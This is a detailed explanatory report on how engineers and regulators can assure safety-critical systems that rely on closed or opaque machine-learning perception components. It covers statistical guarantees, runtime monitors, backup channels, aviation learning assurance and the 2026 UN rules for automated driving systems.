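Two other methods also work from outputs alone and don't assume that scores follow a normal distribution. Randomized smoothing protects a classifier's answer against small changes to its input. The system adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and gives the most common answer. If one answer wins with probability q, which must be above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change to the image smaller than

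σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the winning answer. Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a fraction q of a normal distribution lies, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Engineers have to estimate q by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Within that limit, it covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

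The guarantee covers only small changes. With noise of a quarter of the brightness range and q = 0.99, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is less than half a step per value on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, so a car would have to classify many noisy copies of every camera image while driving. If the most common answer is wrong, changes within the limit will not correct it.

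Conformal prediction does deal with correctness. Suppose a hospital has 999 scans with known diagnoses and scores each one by how poorly the correct diagnosis fits the model's output. It takes the 950th lowest score as a cut-off. For each new scan, the system then lists every diagnosis that scores at or below the cut-off, which may mean "tumour", "no tumour" or both. If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, its correct diagnosis's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The list therefore contains the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time, however bad the model is, although a bad model produces longer lists.

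Levy and Perl suggest conformal prediction as one research direction for cases where the bell curve doesn't fit. Its guarantee is only an average, so if 5% of the patients are children, the system could be wrong about every child and still be right 95% of the time overall. The guarantee also stops holding if the hospital buys a different scanner, because the new scans don't come from the same source as the old ones.

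Strict limits again require a lot of data. To guarantee at most 1 error in 2,000, engineers need at least 1,999 labelled examples, and for an error rate of 10⁻⁹ they need about a billion. With fewer, the list must always include every possible answer to meet the guarantee. A doctor who receives such a list can order another test, but an emergency braking system must either brake or not.

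## Can the rest of the system make up for a component that cannot be trusted?

A system can be safer than its learned component if another part catches the component's errors before they do harm, as in the camera-guided landing system that Durand and colleagues sketched. An assessor who cannot inspect the pedestrian detector's weights can then draw much of the evidence from parts that people can inspect. Those parts help less the more often they fail when the detector does.

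### Limits, monitors and backups

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on outputs. For example, a neural network might choose the dose from an insulin pump while a few lines of ordinary code cap the dose per hour. An assessor can verify those lines in the usual way, and the cap holds whatever the weights are. But a limit works only if someone can say in advance which outputs are dangerous. It would not work for the pedestrian detector, whose most dangerous output, drawing no box, is also the correct output for an empty road.

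A runtime monitor can take into account the situation as well as the component's output. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Engineers turn that aim into a rule a monitor can check: the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser, must exceed the robot's braking distance. Engineers keep such monitors simple so that they are highly reliable.

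If the monitor has a backup controller, engineers call the arrangement Simplex. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions. The backup is a simple controller that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety, and switches to it before it loses that ability. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes this pattern as run-time assurance.

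The monitor must trigger the backup early enough for the vehicle to stop. Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 20 metres per second, its backup system slows it at 5 metres per second squared, and the handover takes half a second. The vehicle covers 10 metres during the handover and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must act by the time a stationary obstacle is 50 metres away. If it acts at 45 metres, the vehicle will hit the obstacle even if the backup has been perfectly verified. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch, the backup and the laser. A bad network would not cause this kind of collision, although it might trigger the backup too often for the vehicle to be practical.

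### Catching the component's own errors

This pattern is harder to apply on a public road. Ferreira and colleagues point out that an emergency brake should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser reading isn't enough to distinguish the two. A car that stopped for every object would be close to unusable, so the monitor has to check the learned component itself. Some methods Ferreira and colleagues survey examine the activity of hidden neurons, which the car maker can't see because the file is encrypted. The car maker can still monitor the detector's inputs and outputs and compare them with readings from other sensors.

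An input monitor checks for images unlike the training data. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error raises an alarm. SafeML, an open-source toolkit, instead compares the statistics of a buffer of recent inputs with those of trusted data. Its documentation gives no universally safe buffer size or alarm threshold, so experts have to choose them for each application. Because the buffer takes time to fill, this method suits gradual changes, such as thickening fog, better than sudden ones, such as a cow stepping into the road.

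A detector may cope with a strange image and fail on an ordinary one, so Ferreira and colleagues want engineers to judge monitors by the errors they catch. They also cite a comparison in which several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in the original papers. Two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so an image can be easy for the autoencoder but hard for the detector. If the supplier also withholds the training images, the car maker has to guess which images resemble them.

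Engineers can also reject answers that the component gives with low confidence. Most classifiers score every possible label, but neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers. The SPROUT monitor therefore combines several signs of doubt, and it needs no access to the weights (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, 2026). For images, the signs are the top score, how evenly the scores are spread, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and whether other networks give the same answer. A second model, trained on the mistakes of many classifiers, uses these signs to decide whether to accept the answer.

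Khokhar and colleagues assembled about 35 datasets and kept some back for testing. In the best case, a simple classifier mislabelled 22.6% of a set of network-traffic records. The monitor, SPROUT, rejected 22.6% of the classifier's answers, and all the remaining answers were correct. SPROUT had consulted other classifiers, including more powerful kinds, so it may have succeeded partly because those classifiers were better than the one being checked.

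The results for images were mixed. On photographs of food, the monitor cut one network's errors from 16.7% of images to 3.3%, missing about 1 error in 5. It caught almost all the errors on another image collection, but few on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. It also made classification about five times slower, which is a serious drawback for a brake.

Agreement with other networks was by far the most useful sign for images. It accounted for 48% on Khokhar and colleagues' measure of importance, compared with 9% for the autoencoder. This was a weak test of the autoencoder, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images and few would have been unfamiliar.

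Other monitors check whether outputs make physical sense. A pedestrian should not disappear and reappear between successive images, and a second camera or a laser scanner should detect an object where the detector reports one. Ferreira and colleagues consider checks against other sensors very powerful for locating objects, but simple sensors offer little help with pure classification. For instance, no simple sensor could confirm whether a shadow on a medical scan is a tumour.

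### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures. If the monitor's misses have nothing to do with what made the model fail, the system's failure rate is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Now suppose that in 1% of the model's failures, the same cause also defeats the monitor. Low sun might blind a camera that both of them use. The rate becomes

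10⁻⁴ × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This rate is 11 times as high. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. Even if the monitor never missed anything else, the rate would still be 10⁻⁶, so giving the monitor its own sensor would help more than refining its software.

The monitor's miss rate is also hard to measure. Under the zero-failure bound, the monitor must catch about 3,000 model failures without missing any to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. At one failure every 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of operation. Engineers can provoke failures instead, but they have to argue that these resemble the failures that will happen on the road. A monitor that missed 1 failure in 5, as SPROUT did with the food photographs, would only reduce the rate of uncaught failures from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

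### Why separate versions fail together

Engineers have long hoped to get around the limits of a single program by having separate teams write versions from one specification and having the system follow the majority. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three versions that each run once a second and give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the majority is wrong at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without the assumption of independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

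Testing can't establish that versions of a program fail independently enough to claim a system failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Engineers would have to show that every pair of versions fails together less often than that, which takes the same impractical amount of testing as a single program would.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 separately written versions of one program failed independently. Students at two universities wrote the versions from the same specification, and the experimenters ran each version on a million inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson as rejecting independence for this problem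 at the 99% confidence level.

Later theory explains that programs written by people who never spoke to each other can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails, the input was probably hard. Suppose 1 encounter in 100 involves a person in a dark raincoat at dusk. Two pedestrian detectors each miss 1 in 10 of these people and nobody else, so each misses 1 person in 1,000 overall. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But in the hard encounters, which are 1 in 100 of the total, both miss 1 person in 100. They therefore fail together once in 10,000 encounters, 100 times as often as the multiplication suggests, even though neither detector influences the other.

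Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives the general formula, which comes from Littlewood and Miller:

probability that both fail = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here pfd is each version's overall probability of failure on demand, and θ is its chance of failing on a particular input. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the versions tend to have higher chances of failing on the same inputs. Rushby notes that the same applies to a system and its monitor.

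The covariance can also be negative. If the second detector used radar and missed people only in a different 1% of encounters, the two would never miss the same person. A different kind of sensor is therefore likely to help more than another network trained on the same photographs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write, but versions written by one language model could easily contain the same mistakes.

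Diversity can still be worth having. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that Knight and Leveson's experiment also showed considerable benefits on average. The diverse software in Airbus's flight control systems has flown for many years with apparently no critical failure. But an assessor has to determine how much diversity has helped one particular system, which Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, judge essentially as difficult as assessing the whole system as a black box.

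### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by having the assessor estimate the chance that the second channel is perfect, rather than how often it fails. A perfect channel is free of any fault that could cause a critical failure.

The idea grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was faultless, so the system was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that an assessor might believe its design has no faults.

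Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of system failure is therefore no higher than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault was settled when its designers finished it, and knowing the answer would not help anyone predict whether A will fail on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

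probability of system failure ≤ pfd_A × pnp_B

where pnp_B is the probability that B is not perfect. If A just meets the Sizewell requirement and the assessor gives B a 1% chance of being imperfect (an invented figure), the bound is 10⁻⁵. It is cautious, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

Burns and Littlewood derive the same bound for systems that run continuously. If A fails once in 10,000 hours and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. This matches the earlier figure for a monitor with independent failures, but it doesn't require independence. Unlike that figure, it averages over two possibilities. The system never fails from a design fault if B is perfect, but every copy of it might fail as often as once in 10,000 hours if B is imperfect.

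Channel B's simplicity matters because, to claim it is perfect, people must be able to write down its critical properties, prove that the design has them, and check the proof. A learned perception component can't be channel B, since everyone expects it to make mistakes, but it can be channel A, for which the assessor needs only a failure probability and can get one from black-box testing. Nuclear regulators in Britain, Canada and the United States also prefer to rely on the surrounding architecture rather than trust the model.

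Even simple designs with proofs can be wrong. Burns and Littlewood describe a method for checking that messages on a car's data network arrive on time. Its developers "proved" it correct in 1994, and car makers had used it on at least 20 million cars when researchers found a flaw in 2007. The flaw would not have made any messages late. Burns and Littlewood still consider it reasonable to put the chance of imperfection below 1 in 1,000 for a simple timing analysis with good tools and tests, but they accept that this figure rests largely on judgement.

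The assessor also has to estimate both numbers, and a single mistake can make both estimates wrong. For example, if the engineers misunderstood which situations are dangerous, A's tests and B's proof may both address the wrong situations. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but this difficulty remains.

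Both channels can also depend on the same sensor processing. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 off Australia, in which a poor algorithm for filtering out spikes in sensor data had no diverse backup.

### Where the backup runs out

Shutting down a reactor ends most of the dangers that its protection system guards against, but a car in the fast lane has no safe state within easy reach. Ferreira and colleagues find that complex systems that rely on cameras usually fall back on emergency braking or a human driver, and warn that braking hard may be unsafe on a highway. Car regulators consider gentler fallback manoeuvres, but a car still has to perceive its surroundings to pull over. Ferreira and colleagues note that a simple controller without machine learning is often hard to design.

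When a detector misses a pedestrian, a monitor can catch the error only by finding the pedestrian, which simple, verifiable code can't do reliably. A laser scanner is a partial solution because it can detect that something solid is close ahead without identifying it. That may be good enough for last-moment braking.

False alarms limit how sensitive engineers can make a monitor. Researchers often report how many bad inputs a monitor catches when its threshold is set to accept 95% of valid ones. At ten images a second, a monitor with that setting would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but the car then has less distance left in which to brake.

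Needless reactions can also cause accidents. Suppose a monitor brakes needlessly once in 100 hours, and 1 in 1,000 of these stops leads to a rear-end collision (invented figures). The monitor then causes 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, 100 times the 10⁻⁷ calculated by the multiplication. Adding a second channel that can brake on its own reduces missed emergencies but may increase needless braking.

Handing control to a human works badly when there is little time. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres every second, so a driver who takes five seconds to look up and understand the situation travels about 140 metres in that time. The driver may also have stopped watching long before. If the component fails once in 10,000 hours and the driver spends 400 hours a year in the car, the average wait for a failure is 25 years. The driver has no reason to stay alert during those years, and a better component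 makes the wait longer. A safety case that relies on drivers to catch failures therefore needs evidence from people who have supervised the system through months of uneventful driving, because alert test drivers in their first hour will do much better than they do.

Hospitals have more time. If a monitor rejects a scan reader's answer, a radiologist can read the scan that afternoon. But the radiologist would never see the wrong answers that the monitor accepted unless the hospital also sent a random sample of accepted scans.

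## How does aviation plan to certify learned components?

Aviation certifies ordinary software by tracing requirements to code, which doesn't work for a neural network. Regulators plan to keep the rest of the process, so engineers will still analyse hazards, assign each item a software level from A to E, and test the whole aircraft. For the learned component, tracing will be replaced by "learning assurance", an idea proposed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Developers will have to show that they chose suitable data, trained the component properly and checked that it generalises, meaning that it works on inputs that were not in its training data. *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (Aviation Today, 2021) quotes an explanation in which the agency called generalisation the main challenge.

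### From operational domain to independent test

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's process looks more like a W. In the middle, developers train the network and verify it as a mathematical function, then install it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

The steps below use the example of a camera system that finds the runway during landing. EASA studied one with the Swiss company Daedalean and uses it as an example in its concept paper on machine learning. The FAA has also flight-tested this kind of system with Daedalean, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. The figures in the steps are invented.

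Engineers start by defining the operational domain. They might limit a runway detector to paved runways, daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres and the last 3 nautical miles of a normal approach.

The engineers then write requirements for the data, including how accurate the labels must be. From 3 nautical miles away, a runway 30 metres wide is about 10 pixels wide in an image that is 2,000 pixels across and covers 60 degrees. If a labeller misplaces the runway's edge by one pixel, the label is off by about 3 metres, and the engineers have to decide whether a landing aircraft can tolerate that error.

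Next, they check whether the data are representative and whether they are complete, meaning that they cover the whole operational domain. Completeness requires a lot of data. Dividing just six factors, such as sun angle and runway surface, into five bands each gives 15,625 combinations, or about 1.6 million images at 100 per combination. A single landing approach can yield hundreds of images, but they are nearly identical and mostly fall into one combination.

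The developers train the network only after that. They use one set of images to adjust the weights and another to choose between versions, and they reserve a third for the final test. They also record the data, settings and software they used so that another team could repeat the training.

The trained model is verified by measuring its errors on images not used in training, both overall and for each condition. Blur, glare and other disturbances are also added to the images to measure how quickly performance falls.

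The developers then convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer. This may mean cutting each weight from 32 bits to 8, which can change the outputs, so they repeat the tests on that computer and compare the results. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, treats this implementation step as entirely traditional, because the trained model is a mathematical function that engineers have to program correctly.

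Finally, people who did not develop the model check the data and training records and test the finished component independently.

### What a generalisation bound can promise

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on the data used to measure it. Suppose a network's weights take up k bits in total, so training selects one of 2ᵏ possible networks. For any single network chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its error rate on n images being more than t below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens for at least one of the possible networks is therefore at most 2ᵏ × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

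true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A modest detector with a million 8-bit weights has k = 8 million. With 100,000 training images, the added term is about 5.3, or 530 percentage points. This bound is useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the term to 1 percentage point would take about 28 billion images.

The bound is far better for images that the developers kept aside. The network was fixed before they tested it on these images, so there is only one candidate and the k ln 2 term disappears. About 15,000 independent test images are then enough for a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence. Researchers have derived tighter bounds from training data, but an assessor generally needs the weights or training records to check them. A test-set bound needs only the outputs, so an aircraft maker can calculate one even for a closed model,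 as long as the supplier did not train on the test images.

Both bounds hold only for independent, representative images, which is partly why learning assurance includes so many checks on data.

### A failure budget for landing

A margin of 1 percentage point is too loose for a landing system. Durand and colleagues set a limit of one failure in a billion approaches for the pitch-angle function of their camera-guided system, but allowed its learned runway detector one failure in 10,000. The conventional systems around the detector have to make up the 100,000-fold difference.

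Testing the detector to its share of this budget is feasible. The zero-failure bound requires about 30,000 approaches without a failure, or 5,000 flight hours at ten minutes per approach. A handful of aircraft could fly that in a year or two. Testing the complete function to its own target would take 3 billion approaches, or about 57,000 years of continuous flight.

The engineers also need to test the detector on enough different runways. Suppose they fly all 30,000 approaches to 20 randomly chosen runways, and the detector's success depends entirely on how a runway looks. For example, it might confuse a particular runway with a parallel taxiway on every approach. The engineers would then have only 20 independent tests. If the detector succeeds on all 20 runways, they can claim with 95% confidence only that it would fail on fewer than 14% of runways. They could avoid this problem by limiting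 the operational domain to a list of named runways and testing the detector on every one, which would make the certificate less useful but much easier to justify.

### When the supplier keeps the model closed

An aircraft maker that buys a runway detector with closed weights can define the operational domain, run the detector on the aircraft's computer and test it with its own images. It can't complete the steps in between. Without the training data, it can't check whether the data cover the operational domain or are labeled accurately. It also can't repeat the training or compare the file it received with the network the supplier trained. If both companies took images from the same public collection, the detector may have been trained on the aircraft maker's test images.

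Pre-trained models leave a similar gap in the documentation of training data, even when their weights are public. Developers often take a network that another organisation trained on millions of ordinary photographs and train it further on pictures of runways. They can document the runway pictures but may know little about the photographs.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. This suggests testing outputs alone would not satisfy the agency. EASA also advises authorities to ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment.

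The FAA leaves more room for closed models. Its roadmap anticipates an industry standard for black-box validation of some learned components, where that strategy is adequate, but sets no date for it. An interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues for relying on behaviour more broadly, verifying each feature by what it does and how it affects safety, regardless of how developers built it. This could work for the landing budget's limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches, which black-box tests can support, but not for a limit of one in a billion.

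A supplier can also open its records to regulators without giving them to its customer. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* describes how two companies divide the work on PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Daedalean supplies the neural-network technology, and the American avionics maker Avidyne applied for the certificate in December 2021. Delegations from the FAA and EASA have since made several week-long visits to Daedalean's offices, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025). This arrangement depends on the supplier wanting to sell to aviation, and a company that makes a general-purpose vision model has much less reason to host auditors.

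### EASA's rules so far

EASA has already made some of its guidance binding. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, meaning an extra requirement for a novel feature that existing rules don't adequately cover. It adds to the specifications for small aeroplanes and requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first edition of EASA's concept paper. Which objectives apply depends on the kind of AI system and how critical it is. The concept paper's second edition, from March 2024, is more detailed, but EASA says it is still not definitive guidance.

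EASA sorts AI systems into four levels according to how they divide work with people. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. A Level 1 system assists people, a Level 2 system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no real-time human intervention. These levels are separate from software levels A to E. A system that only advises a pilot is Level 1, but bad advice could still be dangerous enough to require a high software level.

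On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, covering Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the proposal aligns aviation's requirements with those for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. NPA 2025-07 sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA says the amount of evidence should grow with the safety risk and with how heavily people rely on the system. A software tool that an aviation company uses in its own work may therefore need no qualification if someone independently checks all its outputs, but does need it if people rely on unchecked outputs for safety.

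Public comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The agency had also not yet published a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to each field of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third edition of the concept paper for comment. It adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error).

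### The industry standard and its ceiling

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the standard that aviation companies would use for learning assurance. The American edition is ARP6983 and the European one is ED-324. The committee received about 1,800 comments on the draft in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and then hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

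SAE International and EUROCAE have limited the first edition of their standard to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also leaves out information security and human factors. It covers aircraft and air traffic control equipment, but companies can't use it for airborne components whose hazard analysis requires a software level above C, the level for major failure conditions. FAA guidance allows about one such failure in 100,000 flight hours.

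A network whose failure could by itself crash the aircraft is therefore outside the standard. The standard could cover the runway detector if surrounding systems reduce the consequences of its errors enough for Level C. This limit is sensible while nobody has much experience with the standard, but the standard therefore gives no method for functions whose failure is most dangerous.

### How the FAA differs

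EASA has started with a general framework, while the FAA is learning from individual projects. The FAA agrees on criteria with each applicant in "issue papers" and plans to turn them into general policy as patterns emerge. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for components that have finished learning, because they already require every system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures acceptable. It still needs new methods for showing compliance, and its *Technical Discipline* states that assurance of machine learning cannot rely on traditional methods. The FAA leaves ethics out of its roadmap, whereas EASA includes it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary but different, and suggest ways for them to coexist if the regulators can't fully align them.

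The FAA is studying whether applicants could build their arguments around three "overarching properties". Intent means that the developers have correctly defined what the system should do, and correctness means that the system does it. Innocuity means that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. For instance, a runway detector may also respond to straight roads, and nobody can discover this by reading its weights. The FAA warns in its roadmap that engineers may be unable to identify such abnormal behaviour in advance, so it suggests extensive stress tests of the component, followed by failure tests of the system and the aircraft.

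Like the industry committee, the FAA wants to start with less critical uses, such as small drones and experimental aircraft. In 2024 it thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical components within three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran until 2024, concludes that significant advances are still needed.

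### What regulators have approved

As of October 2025, regulators had not certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation, according to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*. Daedalean expected PilotEye to be the first such product based on machine learning. It uses a camera to look for gliders, birds and other hazards that may not broadcast their position, and alerts the pilot. PilotEye supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems, and its network doesn't change in flight.

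Avidyne and Daedalean are seeking Level C approval for PilotEye, a system that only advises the pilot. It had passed two of its four audits by mid-2025, and the third was due to begin that summer. AIN reported at the time that the companies expected a certificate by the end of the year, four years after Avidyne applied.

Machine learning has already influenced the critical function of collision avoidance in a limited way. The FAA notes that the latest standards, known as ACAS X, use risk models developed through machine learning.

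### Does a good process give a failure rate?

Littlewood and Strigini's objection to exempting conventional software from numerical targets also applies to learning assurance. Good records show how carefully developers worked, but not how often the component will fail. Two teams could follow the same process and produce runway detectors with very different error rates, and an assessor could discover the difference only by measuring the detectors' errors.

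Defenders of process evidence can point to the safety record of airliner software under DO-178C, which also assigns no failure rate. SAE International and EUROCAE similarly say that a deployed machine-learning model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

This reply is weaker for learned perception, because everyone expects a runway detector to make some errors. It can be "correct" only in the sense that its errors stay within a stated limit. The same presentation likewise equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and tolerance of errors. An assessor therefore needs statistical evidence that the component stays within its limit.

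The process evidence is still necessary because it supports the assumptions behind those statistics. It can show that the test images match the operational domain, that their labels are accurate, and that the developers did not train on them.

Starting with less critical uses would also give learned components a service record of their own. If one flew for a million hours without a dangerous failure, the zero-failure bound would support a claim of at most about three such failures per million hours. That rate is low enough for a major failure condition but 3,000 times too high for a catastrophic one.

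## How do vehicle regulators judge automated driving systems?

Aviation regulators plan to start with learned components in less critical roles, but car regulators already have to judge vehicles that drive themselves. In these vehicles, learned components detect pedestrians and often choose the manoeuvre too. Engineers call the hardware and software that together do all the driving an automated driving system (ADS). In Europe and Japan, an authority has to approve a vehicle with an ADS before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the maker declares that its vehicle meets federal standards, and the regulator investigates if something goes wrong. Two new UN regulations are meant to work with both arrangements.

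### The UN regulations of 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the new rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because two treaties govern vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, which doesn't issue approvals.

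Both texts require much the same evidence. The maker must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and acting on incidents throughout the ADS's life. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check this system. The maker must also test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that its simulator is credible. It then assembles the results into a safety case. Once the vehicles are on the road, the maker must monitor them and report serious incidents.

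An assessor working under these rules mostly reads documents: a description of the ADS and its operational domain, the safety case with its test results, and the evidence about the simulator. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarises the global regulation's provisions and lists no right to examine a neural network's weights. To see them, an assessor would probably have to argue that the safety case is incomplete without them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, still warns that the rules could expose confidential business information.

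Assessors can also run confirmatory tests to check the maker's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, draft guidance says that assessors may draw test scenarios from the system description and the safety case, and may test inside, at the edge of or outside the operational domain. Suppose a maker claims that its car will leave the motorway when fog cuts visibility to 100 metres. The assessor can test the car at 120, 100 and 80 metres without knowing anything about the network that detects fog. But 50 such tests without a failure show only that the system's failure rate in such tests is below about 6%.

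If the ADS contributes to a collision during testing, the draft guidance asks the maker to analyse the root cause and show that it has been addressed before approval. This is difficult with an opaque model, because the maker can retrain a detector until it detects the person it missed and still not know why it missed them.

### Why there are so few pass marks

The co-chair of the group that drafted the automated driving rules told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reports than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reproduces the minutes.

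Older UN rules for automatic emergency braking contain strict tests. In one, a dummy pedestrian crosses the car's path at 5 km/h, and the car must avoid it or slow down by a set amount. This is a reasonable way to check a single function. But an automated driving system has to handle far more situations than anyone could write tests for, and a developer who knew the tests could train the system to pass them.

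The new rules instead state general duties. An ADS must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and its driving must not cause collisions. The Alliance objects that nobody has defined this driver or explained how a manufacturer could prove equivalence. It also objects that the rules on simulators cover even the qualifications of individual staff but don't specify how much testing is enough. The complaint about testing is hard to answer. The draft guidance suggests judging coverage by environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule, but acknowledges that none of these alone can establish coverage. In guidance on testing how the ADS falls back to a safer state, the European Commission proposed removing references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes.

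Driving behaviour can be tested numerically. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. An independent tester could test a closed system in the same way, and a regulator could set the pass mark. It would be easy to catch a system this dangerous with such a test, but harder to catch one only slightly more dangerous than a human driver.

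Neither regulation was immediately binding. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to member countries on 30 July 2026. It takes effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The global regulation does not directly bind car makers. Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start bringing it into national law, and a country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. China's representative said that China was basing its own, more detailed regulation on the draft.

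### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

Under type approval, a maker submits a vehicle type to a national authority, which examines the evidence and grants or refuses approval. Under American self-certification, the maker itself certifies that its vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and sells them without prior government approval. NHTSA can then investigate and order a recall if it finds a safety defect, even in a vehicle that meets every standard.

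Makers must be able to check compliance for themselves, so US law requires federal standards to be objective and measurable. The Alliance argues that audits of management systems don't fit this model, because they depend on the auditor's judgement and set no minimum level of performance. Auditing a process doesn't give a failure rate, and neither does learning assurance in aviation. But the Alliance also says that a measurable benchmark for human driving is still a matter of research, so the objective standard it would prefer doesn't exist yet.

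Most federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. NHTSA has reviewed 81 of them to see how they apply to vehicles with an ADS and new designs, and asked for comments in *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025). Changing these standards could make it easier to certify a car without a steering wheel, but would not add a test of whether the car detects pedestrians. In February 2026 the Alliance still described federal rules specific to automated driving as forthcoming. Where state law allows, a company can therefore run a driverless car with ordinary controls even if no federal assessor has judged how it drives.

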